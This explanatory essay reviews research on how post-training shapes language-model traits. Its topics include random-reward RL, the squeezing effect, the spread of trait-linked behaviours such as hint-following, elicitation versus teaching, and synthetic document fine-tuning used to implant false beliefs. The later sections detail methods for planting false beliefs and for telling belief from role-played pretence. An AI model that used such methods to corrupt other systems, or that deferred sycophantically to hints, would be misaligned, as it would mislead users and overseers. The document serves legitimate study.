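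But a random reward shouldn't favour code, because answers with and without code earn the same reward on average. Shao and colleagues attributed the drift towards code to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token at 80% can gain 16 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points.

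Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain but attributed it partly to memorisation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test that Qwen could not have memorised, both models' rates were zero. Much of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards helped, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and identifies layers of the network that seem to activate them.

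*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and scores often rose without it. Random rewards without clipping also raised the score of a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell. A smaller Qwen model that may also have memorised the test didn't improve in the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain the gains and that stronger models benefit more.

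Their evidence against memorisation is weaker than this suggests because, by their account, the Llama model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems. They propose that random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct, but this doesn't explain an improvement, since the average push towards correct answers in their formula is zero. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes made reasoning worse. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation but warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect better capability. The cause remains unsettled, so the results are better evidence that model families differ before reinforcement learning than that random rewards reliably strengthen common behaviours.

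### How one example changes other answers

The two-behaviour calculation covers a single prompt. To explain reach, we also need to know how training on one prompt changes answers to another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split that effect into three factors. For a training prompt x with target reply y, and any other prompt x′, a small update gives

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y),

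where η is the learning rate.

G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. It is large when the model gives the target a low probability and shrinks as training raises that probability. K measures how strongly the model's outputs for the two prompts, each with its reply so far, depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is near zero, training on x leaves the answer to x′ almost unchanged. A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. This conversion depends on the current probabilities at x′ because they must add up to one.

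When a network that recognises handwritten digits is trained on a picture of a 4, it also becomes more likely to call a 9 a 4. The two digits look similar, so an update on one strongly affects the network's output for the other. Adding up such effects over a whole run requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption for digits and for language models.

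Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 demonstrations and tracked the probabilities of replies other than the targets. Rephrasings of a target became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as the target took a growing share of the probability. A good reply to one training question kept becoming more likely as an answer to a different one. They suggest that this could cause a model to answer one question with facts from another. Training on one ChatGPT reply also strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT replies, even when their meanings were very different.

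These side effects make the sampling limit less strict. A behaviour that never appears on one prompt may be common on another, and rewarding it there can raise its probability on both. Rewarding a milder version may also make the full version more likely. Reward may therefore still teach a behaviour with a low average probability, if the behaviour is common on some training prompts and K is large enough to spread it to others.

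### Pushing an unlikely answer down

Preference training makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Lowering the probability of a reply that the model would rarely have written can cause what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the logit of a rejected reply, it raises the logit of each other reply in proportion to that reply's current probability, so the most likely reply gets the largest boost.

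For example, suppose a model gives a bland answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% and a rude one 1%. A single update of size 1 against the rude answer changes the three logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The good answer has lost more than half its probability to the bland one, although the update targeted only the rude answer.

Preference training with DPO also raises a preferred answer, which can offset the effect. If the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens following the same prompt, raising one and lowering the other by equal amounts would leave the bland answer's logit unchanged. Longer replies soon diverge, so most of the upward and downward pushes apply in different contexts and may not cancel.

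In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected replies less likely, though the gap between them grew. The average log-probability of the model's top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63. This squeeze, in which pushing a reply down moves probability onto the model's top choices, is strongest when the reply is already unlikely. Most replies in the dataset came from other writers and had low probability under the model. Replies sampled from the model would usually start with higher probability, so pushing them down should cause less of a squeeze.

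They addressed this by training on both the preferred and the rejected replies before starting DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the ordinary version's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes a modified optimiser to reduce it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the three-factor analysis to GRPO and adds a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

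### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trait that is not part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

Write s for how strongly a reply shows the trait, and w for the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of s is the old average of w · s. Since w averages to 1, the change in the trait is

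average(w · s) − average(s) = Cov(w, s).

The covariance is positive if the replies that gain probability show more of the trait than the others. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and exclamation marks appear in 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and changes nothing else, the share of answers with exclamation marks rises from 20% to 28%. If no answer has an exclamation mark, the covariance is zero and exclamation marks can't spread this way. The equation has a second term if the score of a fixed reply changes during training, which can happen with traits measured inside the network.

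Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint suggesting one of the answers, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint in a separate test. Those trained with less accurate hints, or with none, showed almost no effect. At the end of training, the sum of the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on average in every condition.

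Calling this hitchhiking may be misleading. With four answers to choose from, a hint that is right half the time is right twice as often as a guess, so following it directly earns a weak model more reward, while an exclamation mark in the earlier example earns none. Soubki and colleagues also simulated a trait that was linked to good answers but had no effect on reward, and it too rose or fell with the link. We therefore can't tell from the covariance alone whether a trait is a useful shortcut or only accompanies good answers.

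The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler patterns, to follow 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally grew stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers weakened. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To keep the scores of fixed replies constant, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, which would often be impractical in a real training run.

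The close agreement is less impressive than a forecast would be, because w can be computed only after the update, by comparing the model before and after it. In practice, the equation is useful for monitoring, since it can link a growing trait to the replies that training is making more likely. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but the sampling limit would apply again if nearly every reply already had the trait.

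### Where the two accounts differ

Under both accounts, demonstrations of an unlikely behaviour can work quickly if they are informative. In the simple character account, a reply is equally strong evidence whether a person wrote it or the model sampled it and earned a reward. The gradient account also includes how hard it is to get the model to produce that reply. It therefore predicts a much larger gap between demonstrations and rewards for rare behaviours than for common ones, even if the replies imply the same character.

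The accounts' predictions differ more for negative examples. If training against a cruel reply is evidence against cruel characters, kinder replies should become more likely. The squeezing effect can instead make the most common reply more likely and a kind but unusual one less likely. An experimenter could test this by choosing prompts where the most common reply is cold and the kind reply is rare, then training only against a rare cruel reply.

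The character account predicts that a lesson will spread to traits that the same sort of person would have, while the gradient account predicts that it will spread wherever K is large. These predictions would match if the model represented a character with the same weights in every situation, because K would then be large between prompts that reveal that character. But K could also be large because two replies share a style, as with the ChatGPT replies. If training on patient replies in one style made the model adopt that style more than it made it patient elsewhere, the character account would not have predicted the main effect.

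The hint experiment leaves a similar question open. Rewarded answers agreed with the hint more often than chance, so training may have made the Assistant more deferential in general, or the model may have learned only that hints help with multiple-choice arithmetic. The first explanation predicts that the Assistant would also praise a user's bad poem or give in to a mistaken objection, while the covariance between reward and agreement with the hint on the arithmetic task predicts neither. Soubki and colleagues measured only whether the model followed hints in arithmetic.

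## Traits that are drawn out and traits that have to be taught

Both accounts start from what a model tends to do before fine-tuning. To apply either one to a particular trait, a developer needs to know whether the model already has the knowledge and abilities the trait requires. A base model that can argue both sides of a question may need only a few examples to do so regularly. But if the model has to open each reply with a code word from a table the developer has just invented, training has to teach it the table's contents.

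In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish elicitation from teaching. Elicitation brings out something already in the model but hard to reach, while teaching adds something the model lacked. They warn that the two can look the same before training, because a model may score zero on a test whether an ability is hidden or missing.

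Three experiments could help distinguish traits that are drawn out from traits that have to be taught, though each can mislead. The first is to prompt the base model to act as an assistant and see whether the trait appears, but the prompt may itself suggest the trait. The second is to fine-tune the model on unrelated data and see whether that brings the trait out, but the data may still reflect the manner of whoever wrote it. The third is to delete the relevant examples, retrain, and see whether the trait goes away, but this doesn't remove similar examples that the model saw at an earlier stage of training.

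### Filtering Olmo 3's demonstrations

Rosser and Lee tried all three on Olmo 3. They started from the 7-billion-parameter midtrained model and trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 demonstrations. The resulting model gave usable answers 49% of the time, so it was a much weaker assistant than the published one. They chose seven behaviours that seemed more common after fine-tuning: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, validating feelings, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

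The researchers scored every demonstration by how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour. One method had Gemini 3 Flash read the demonstrations. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise the behaviour. A third compared how fine-tuning changed the activations on a demonstration with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The most elaborate method, EK-FAC, estimated each demonstration's influence from gradients. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of demonstrations, retrained the adapter from the midtrained model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

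Targeted removal rarely beat random deletion, except for refusal. Filtering with the probe for ethical frameworks also seemed to work, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the midtrained one on all the other behaviours too. When Rosser and Lee removed increasing amounts of data in order of the judge's scores for both-sides answers, the behaviour declined no faster than with random deletion.

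Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, still brought out most of the behaviours. The model used bold text and validated users' feelings less than it did after full training, and refusals didn't increase. When the experimenters supplemented the coding data with the demonstrations most closely linked to refusal, the model began to refuse.

They also deleted every bold mark from the training data but kept the text, and the share of the model's answers with bold text did not fall. This test is cleaner than removing whole examples because it doesn't depend on a filter finding the right ones. The model must have learned to use bold before this stage, and something in the demonstrations other than bold text made it use bold more often.

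Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," to keep it in role. In a separate check, they counted only the usable answers. For some behaviours, this eliminated the gap between the midtrained and fine-tuned models. The table combines these checks with the training experiments and the earlier test in which both models continued cut-off answers.

| Behaviour | Midtrained model shows it when in role | Midtrained model continues into it | Coding data brings it out | Targeted removal beats random |
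|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, pro-China answers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bold text | Partly | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Validating feelings | Partly | Much less than the fine-tuned model | Weakly | No |
| Refusing and redirecting | Little | Much less than the fine-tuned model | No | Yes |

This stage of training seems to have taught refusal and drawn out the four traits in the top row. Validating feelings is harder to classify because Rosser and Lee conclude that fine-tuning taught it, yet they could not filter it out.

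Only about 50 of the 25,000 demonstrations (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 2,500 demonstrations should have been more than enough to remove them all. But the judge was told to ignore a demonstration's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have given some of those 50 a low score. Deleting every demonstration that contained the words would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report trying it. Even that might not have worked if the other replies were warm enough to suggest a character who says such things.

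### Whether the filters worked at all

The filters might have been bad at finding the relevant examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, so they knew which examples were responsible. They then used each filtering method to remove half of the mixture.

| Removal method | Risky examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
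|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find a harmful source, but this was an easier problem than the main experiment because the source made up half the data and differed obviously from the rest. If a behaviour came from faint hints in thousands of ordinary demonstrations, no filter that removed 10% of them could reduce it much. The results also depended on more than the number of bad examples removed, since EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation comparison did but left twice as much misalignment.

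Rosser and Lee think such faint hints are one possible explanation for their main result. The other, which they favour for Olmo 3, is that the midtrained model could already play assistants with most of these behaviours, and fine-tuning made it play them more consistently. They say confirming this would take further work.

Olmo 3's midtraining data included the demonstrations for Tülu 3, an earlier assistant, and the developers reused some of the same material for fine-tuning. Filtering the fine-tuning data therefore couldn't undo what the model had already learned from similar examples. The model may have learned some of these traits in midtraining, and fine-tuning may then have drawn them out.

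Rosser and Lee repeated parts of the study on the model as it was before midtraining. At first it gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, but after training for four times as long, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than it had on the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings, and coding data alone reproduced less of the full result. Both differences suggest that midtraining had supplied part of these traits. It's unclear where the rest came from, since the longer fine-tuning could have taught it.

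### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly selects from what a model already has predates this study. The 2023 paper *LIMA* describes a LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024). *LIMA* proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

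Lin and colleagues got similar results without training by writing a prompt, URIAL, that made base models follow instructions. Askell and colleagues had earlier done much the same with fourteen sample conversations. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show that light methods work to some degree but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

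The hypothesis was also too vague to test. Some critics, including Lambert, took it to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, and pointed to tasks where scores keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle such disputes by measuring how much information a pretrained model needs before it can do a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

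C(T, δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model.

Without the model, the length is C(T, δ). The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works puts an upper limit on the shortest one's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. They used the model itself to compress the text, so a passage took −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one with even odds takes 1 bit. The measure therefore depends directly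 on the pretraining prior, because examples of behaviour the model already expects take few bits to store.

The main models were checkpoints from before midtraining. Without help, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. Most of the gain therefore took little information, but the last few points might take far more, which is consistent with the critics' results.

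Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. But post-training had included GSM8K's training data, so some of the reduction in program length may have come from practice on very similar problems.

The definition would also work for a disposition if the score were, for example, the share of ambiguous requests that the model answers with a clarifying question. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only mathematics, translation and instruction following. They could not estimate C(T, δ), so their results show how little had to be added but don't measure how much the model already contained.

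### A small change can take a long time to find

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a version of Qwen2.5 7B that could already follow instructions. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised its GSM8K score to 91%. They give the starting score as 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another, so the improvement was about 15 points or about 3. Across six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained.

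Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task. A written solution also contains choices of wording that have nothing to do with getting the answer right, and supervised training trains the model to reproduce those too.

A small change can still take a lot of training to find, so this result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a rare behaviour needed far more rewarded attempts than demonstrations. Similarly, someone who has forgotten a safe's four-digit code may need thousands of tries to open it. The run on GSM8K took about 90,000 attempts to find its 26 bytes, with three passes over 7,500 problems and four attempts at each problem per pass. The model could solve most of the problems from the start, so it had plenty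 of successes to learn from.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also measures the size of the change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. None of these figures gives the number of examples a model needs to pick up a trait.

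Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that follows the training itself. Before each update, they record the model's loss on the next example, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

EDL = (the sum of the losses before each update) − n · (the final loss on new examples),

where n is the number of training examples. It estimates how much the model has absorbed from the data that also helps on new examples.

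Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.6 bits after eight examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.6 bits after one example, so its losses sum to 3 + 7 × 0.6 = 7.2 bits, and its EDL is 7.2 − 8 × 0.6 = 2.4 bits. The second model's loss falls by 0.3 bits with each example, so its losses sum to 15.6 bits and its EDL is 10.8 bits. The first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching, although a test before and after training would give the same scores for both models.

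In experiments by Donoway and colleagues, when a model already had a skill, the information it absorbed per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. When it lacked the skill, that amount rose at first. Teaching a model to multiply beforehand reduced the information it needed to learn a related task by a factor of 10 to 100, and the learning began to look like elicitation. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example were sometimes enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

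Replies in an unfamiliar format can distort this measure. Loss may drop quickly over the first few examples because the model is learning to begin with "The answer is", even if it still has to learn the task. The result also depends on the learning rate and other settings, so comparisons between traits need the same training method. So far, the measure covers only supervised training.

### How few examples a trait needs

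Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that fine-tuning mostly pushes a model in one fixed direction. They test this with a shift adapter, which adds a single learned vector at each layer. These vectors are the same for every prompt, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the original network. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, average accuracy was 62.0% before training, 74.6% with a shift adapter and 74.5% with a rank-8 LoRA.

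The researchers also trained 14 chat models on 75 behaviours, including languages, personas, formats and attitudes such as sycophancy and hedging. This collection doesn't show which behaviours are easy to train, because every behaviour got the same 160 instructions and the researchers kept only those that worked in all 14 models. They did this to compare how the behaviours are arranged in each model.

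A smaller experiment trained four models to answer in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. With 8 training examples, shift adapters achieved 59% of the improvement they achieved with 80, and with 32 examples they achieved 83%. The models were scored on instructions they had not seen in training.

Gröger and colleagues contrast this with a made-up table that assigned a word to each letter. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, the models gave the right word for 28% of prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with another. The models had to learn the table one entry at a time, whereas a few examples of a pirate were enough to make them talk like one on any subject.

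For the traits, however, the training answers came from the same model following a system prompt, so a prompt could already produce each trait before training began. The experiment shows how little training it takes to draw out such a trait, but it provides limited evidence about traits that no prompt can produce.

How easily a trait can be trained also differs from how easily it can be reached by chance. In another test, Gröger and colleagues made hundreds of random changes to each model's weights. For 4 of the 18 models, some of the altered versions used bullet points more, but no altered version of any model wrote in French or sounded like a pirate or a grumpy critic.

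Learning a trait from a few examples does not prove that the model already had it. Gröger and colleagues trained early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali, with 160 examples for each. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the model could produce at least 40 of them with a LoRA, but only 7 or 8 with a shift adapter, which applies a fixed shift. After 105 billion tokens, it could produce about 40 with a shift adapter. The same training data worked at both stages, but a fixed shift was enough only at the later one. The score measured only which script the model used, so with the early LoRA it may have learned to write Thai letters without learning to write sensible Thai.

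They also tested whether the base model's activations could predict when a fixed push would work. They made up six rules for sorting lists of invented words and, before any fine-tuning, tried to read the correct answer from the activations with a linear classifier. The classifier succeeded for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and shift adapters learned these rules. Both the classifier and the shift adapters failed for the number of vowels. A rank-64 LoRA did somewhat better on vowels in two of the models, reaching 52% and 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. These rules are far simpler than a personality trait, but the same method could show whether a model already represents whatever a trait depends on.

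### A trait that appears once in a thousand replies

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it is guessing, and the phrase "I'm guessing" appears in 0.1% of the base model's answers. A test with 100 answers would miss the phrase about 90% of the time. By the earlier calculation, about 80 demonstrations at a step size of 0.1 would raise its probability to 50%, so the trait looks like a good candidate for elicitation.

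But the developer wants the model to use the phrase only when its answer is a guess. Assume for simplicity that half of its answers are wrong, and that those are the guesses. If the base model uses the phrase in 0.1% of all its answers, it might use it equally often in right and wrong answers, or in 0.19% of the wrong ones and 0.01% of the right ones.

Now suppose that training multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1,000 everywhere, as a fixed push might.

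| "I'm guessing" in the base model | After training, in wrong answers | After training, in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in right and wrong answers | 50% | 50% |
| 19 times as common in wrong answers | 66% | 9% |

If the model already says "I'm guessing" more often when its answer is wrong, pushing it to use the phrase more draws out a useful but imperfect habit. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the push makes the model say it regardless of whether the answer is right, and the developer still has to teach it when to say so. That might take little training if a linear classifier could identify wrong answers from the base model's activations, because the model would already have the information and training would only have to connect it to the phrase.

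The 0.1% could also come from a narrow habit. Perhaps the model always admits to guessing on pub quiz questions, which make up one in a thousand of its prompts, and never does so elsewhere. The trait would then be at full strength, but only on those questions. Such a habit would barely change the EDL on a general mix of prompts. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs improves the average loss by only about πΔ, so saving 10 bits on one prompt in a thousand improves it by about 0.01 bits.

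Before training, the developer could sort a large sample of the base model's answers by subject and by whether they were right. In a sample of 10,000, a phrase equally common in right and wrong answers would appear about five times in each group. A phrase 19 times as common in wrong answers would appear nine or ten times among those and probably not at all among the right ones. The developer would need far fewer answers if they instead compared the probability that the model gives the phrase after right and wrong answers.

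## Training a model against what it already believes

Researchers can test the effect of a low prior more cleanly with facts than with traits, by training a model in the same way on a claim it finds plausible and one it finds absurd, then comparing the results. The results may also suggest how much training an unlikely disposition needs and whether it then holds up under pressure. But a false claim about gravity conflicts with everything a model knows about orbits and tides. A trait like rudeness conflicts with nothing in particular, so it may meet less resistance than an equally improbable claim.

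### Twenty-four false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct believe 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. Five claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the defeat of the December 2024 uprising against Assad in Syria. Five were about slightly earlier events, for example that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they voted to keep them. Another five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane. The remaining nine were egregious falsehoods, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that New Zealand has a third main island, and that honeybees sometimes break the sound barrier.

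Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. For each claim, they described a world in which it is true and had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter on the mixture. Every synthetic document began with a short tag that the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the claim in conversations that had little to do with it. The method is now in fairly regular use, and Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* gives tips on applying it.

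Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that need less compute. One was a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20 they tried. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best temperature to bake a cake.

### Three tests of depth

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers measured how deeply it held each one. They first gave it related tasks. For example, the model trained on the false cake temperature had to write code for a smart oven, advise on bakery kitchen safety, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

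They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

In the last test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, then checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true or false.

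AlphaEdit mostly failed at the related tasks. System prompts did well on those tasks but poorly when the model was challenged. When the models were told that their training had included a falsehood, the one with the Kansas claim in its prompt answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the one trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims, except the most egregious, as true, whether they came from a prompt or from documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and used them to classify statements about the remaining topic. The table gives the results for synthetic documents.

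| Grade of claim | Used in related tasks | Held under challenge | False claims that escaped the stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ended | Yes | Yes | All |
| Slightly earlier events | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Yes | Mostly | None |
| Egregious | Less often | Often not | None |

A model can apply a trained belief in one task and reject it in another. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find what was wrong in a passage about it.

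The probe results are harder to interpret than the behaviour because a probe can detect an implanted claim by something other than its falsity. For example, the synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web text. When the researchers broke one probe down into simpler features, some responded to what is normal or conventional. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon. This may mean the model stores an implanted claim partly as a hypothetical.

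### How plausibility affects the amount of training

Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to each false claim in a two-option question. This probability predicted how well training would implant the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor. Since this was a chat model, the probabilities include the effects of post-training, but post-training probably had little effect on what the model believed about New Zealand's islands.

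The correlation doesn't show whether low probability is the cause. Most of the egregious claims were about science, geography or famous history, which come up in many other texts, while the more plausible ones included minor news stories. Testing an absurd claim about something obscure, such as that a hamlet has nine million residents, would help separate the effect of a claim's improbability from the effect of how many other facts it contradicts.

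The researchers trained the model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000, the model usually endorsed the subtle claims and those about earlier events when asked directly, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, keeping the number of training steps fixed, belief in the more plausible claims barely fell, but belief in one egregious claim, about programmers skipping code marked "ignore below", dropped from 80% to 50%.

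Under the log-odds formula for characters, a very low prior should only modestly increase the number of examples needed, provided each example is strong evidence. That fits the finding that training on documents could get the model to use even the gravity claim. It doesn't explain why the model abandoned the claim so easily after training on 40,000 documents.

### Why the least plausible claims stay shallow

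One explanation is that documents are weaker evidence for an absurd claim. When a model reads about inverse cube gravity, the obvious alternative is that somebody made the text up. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by opening every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the egregious claims, as this explanation predicts.

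But the label had little or no effect on the others, even when it listed which parts of the document were false. A reader weighing evidence would learn almost nothing from an article labelled as a fabrication. The model could recognise the label when asked about it, so its training evidently made little use of that ability. This is a substantial problem for any account that treats training examples as evidence the model interprets sensibly.

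Another explanation is that the model keeps the old knowledge alongside the new. Training on documents makes the model likely to state the inverse cube law in text that resembles them, but it may leave the inverse square law intact elsewhere, so that the model can still use it when asked for errors. On this view, the wording of the question determines which law the model gives.

Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to restore a model's original answer. When Qwen3-32B was told to be critical and reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, its belief in six implanted claims barely changed. It changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on egregious claims those changes were usually towards the truth.

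Showing the trained model a search result that stated the truth substantially reduced its belief in the false claim. But for most kinds of claim, an unmodified model was swayed about as much by a search result supporting a false claim. Both models were deferring to a document in front of them, so the reduction is weak evidence of how deeply the trained model held the belief.

### Believing and pretending

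The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* objects that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the part of a believer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar concern and notes that checking an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief. A model that plays the part thoroughly would also use the claim in related tasks and defend it in an argument.

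One way to tell belief from pretending is to make the false answer harmful, which gives a model that is only pretending a reason to stop. Slocum and colleagues tried this with a model prompted to pretend and with models trained on documents. The pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about earlier events much more often than the trained models. This is good evidence that the documents had done more than teach a role, though the post warns that models will also role-play some beliefs they consider harmful.

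The researchers also put a false claim in the system prompt, told the model to pretend it was true, and trained the model on conversations in which it did so. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed claims of any grade. They think the training changed a pretending character and left the usual truthful one unchanged. The gradient account offers a simpler explanation, which is that the claim and instruction in the prompt may have already made the trained replies so likely that there was little left to learn. However, a similar instruction at the top of documents reduced belief without fully preventing it, so the claim's presence in the context can't be the whole explanation.

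Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, taught Qwen3-8B to treat any claim inside a special tag as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many false claims, each preceded by the claim in the tag, then tested it on claims it had not been trained on. On simple questions, its belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. A model can therefore adopt a belief without being trained on that particular claim if it has already learned to accept claims from that source in general.

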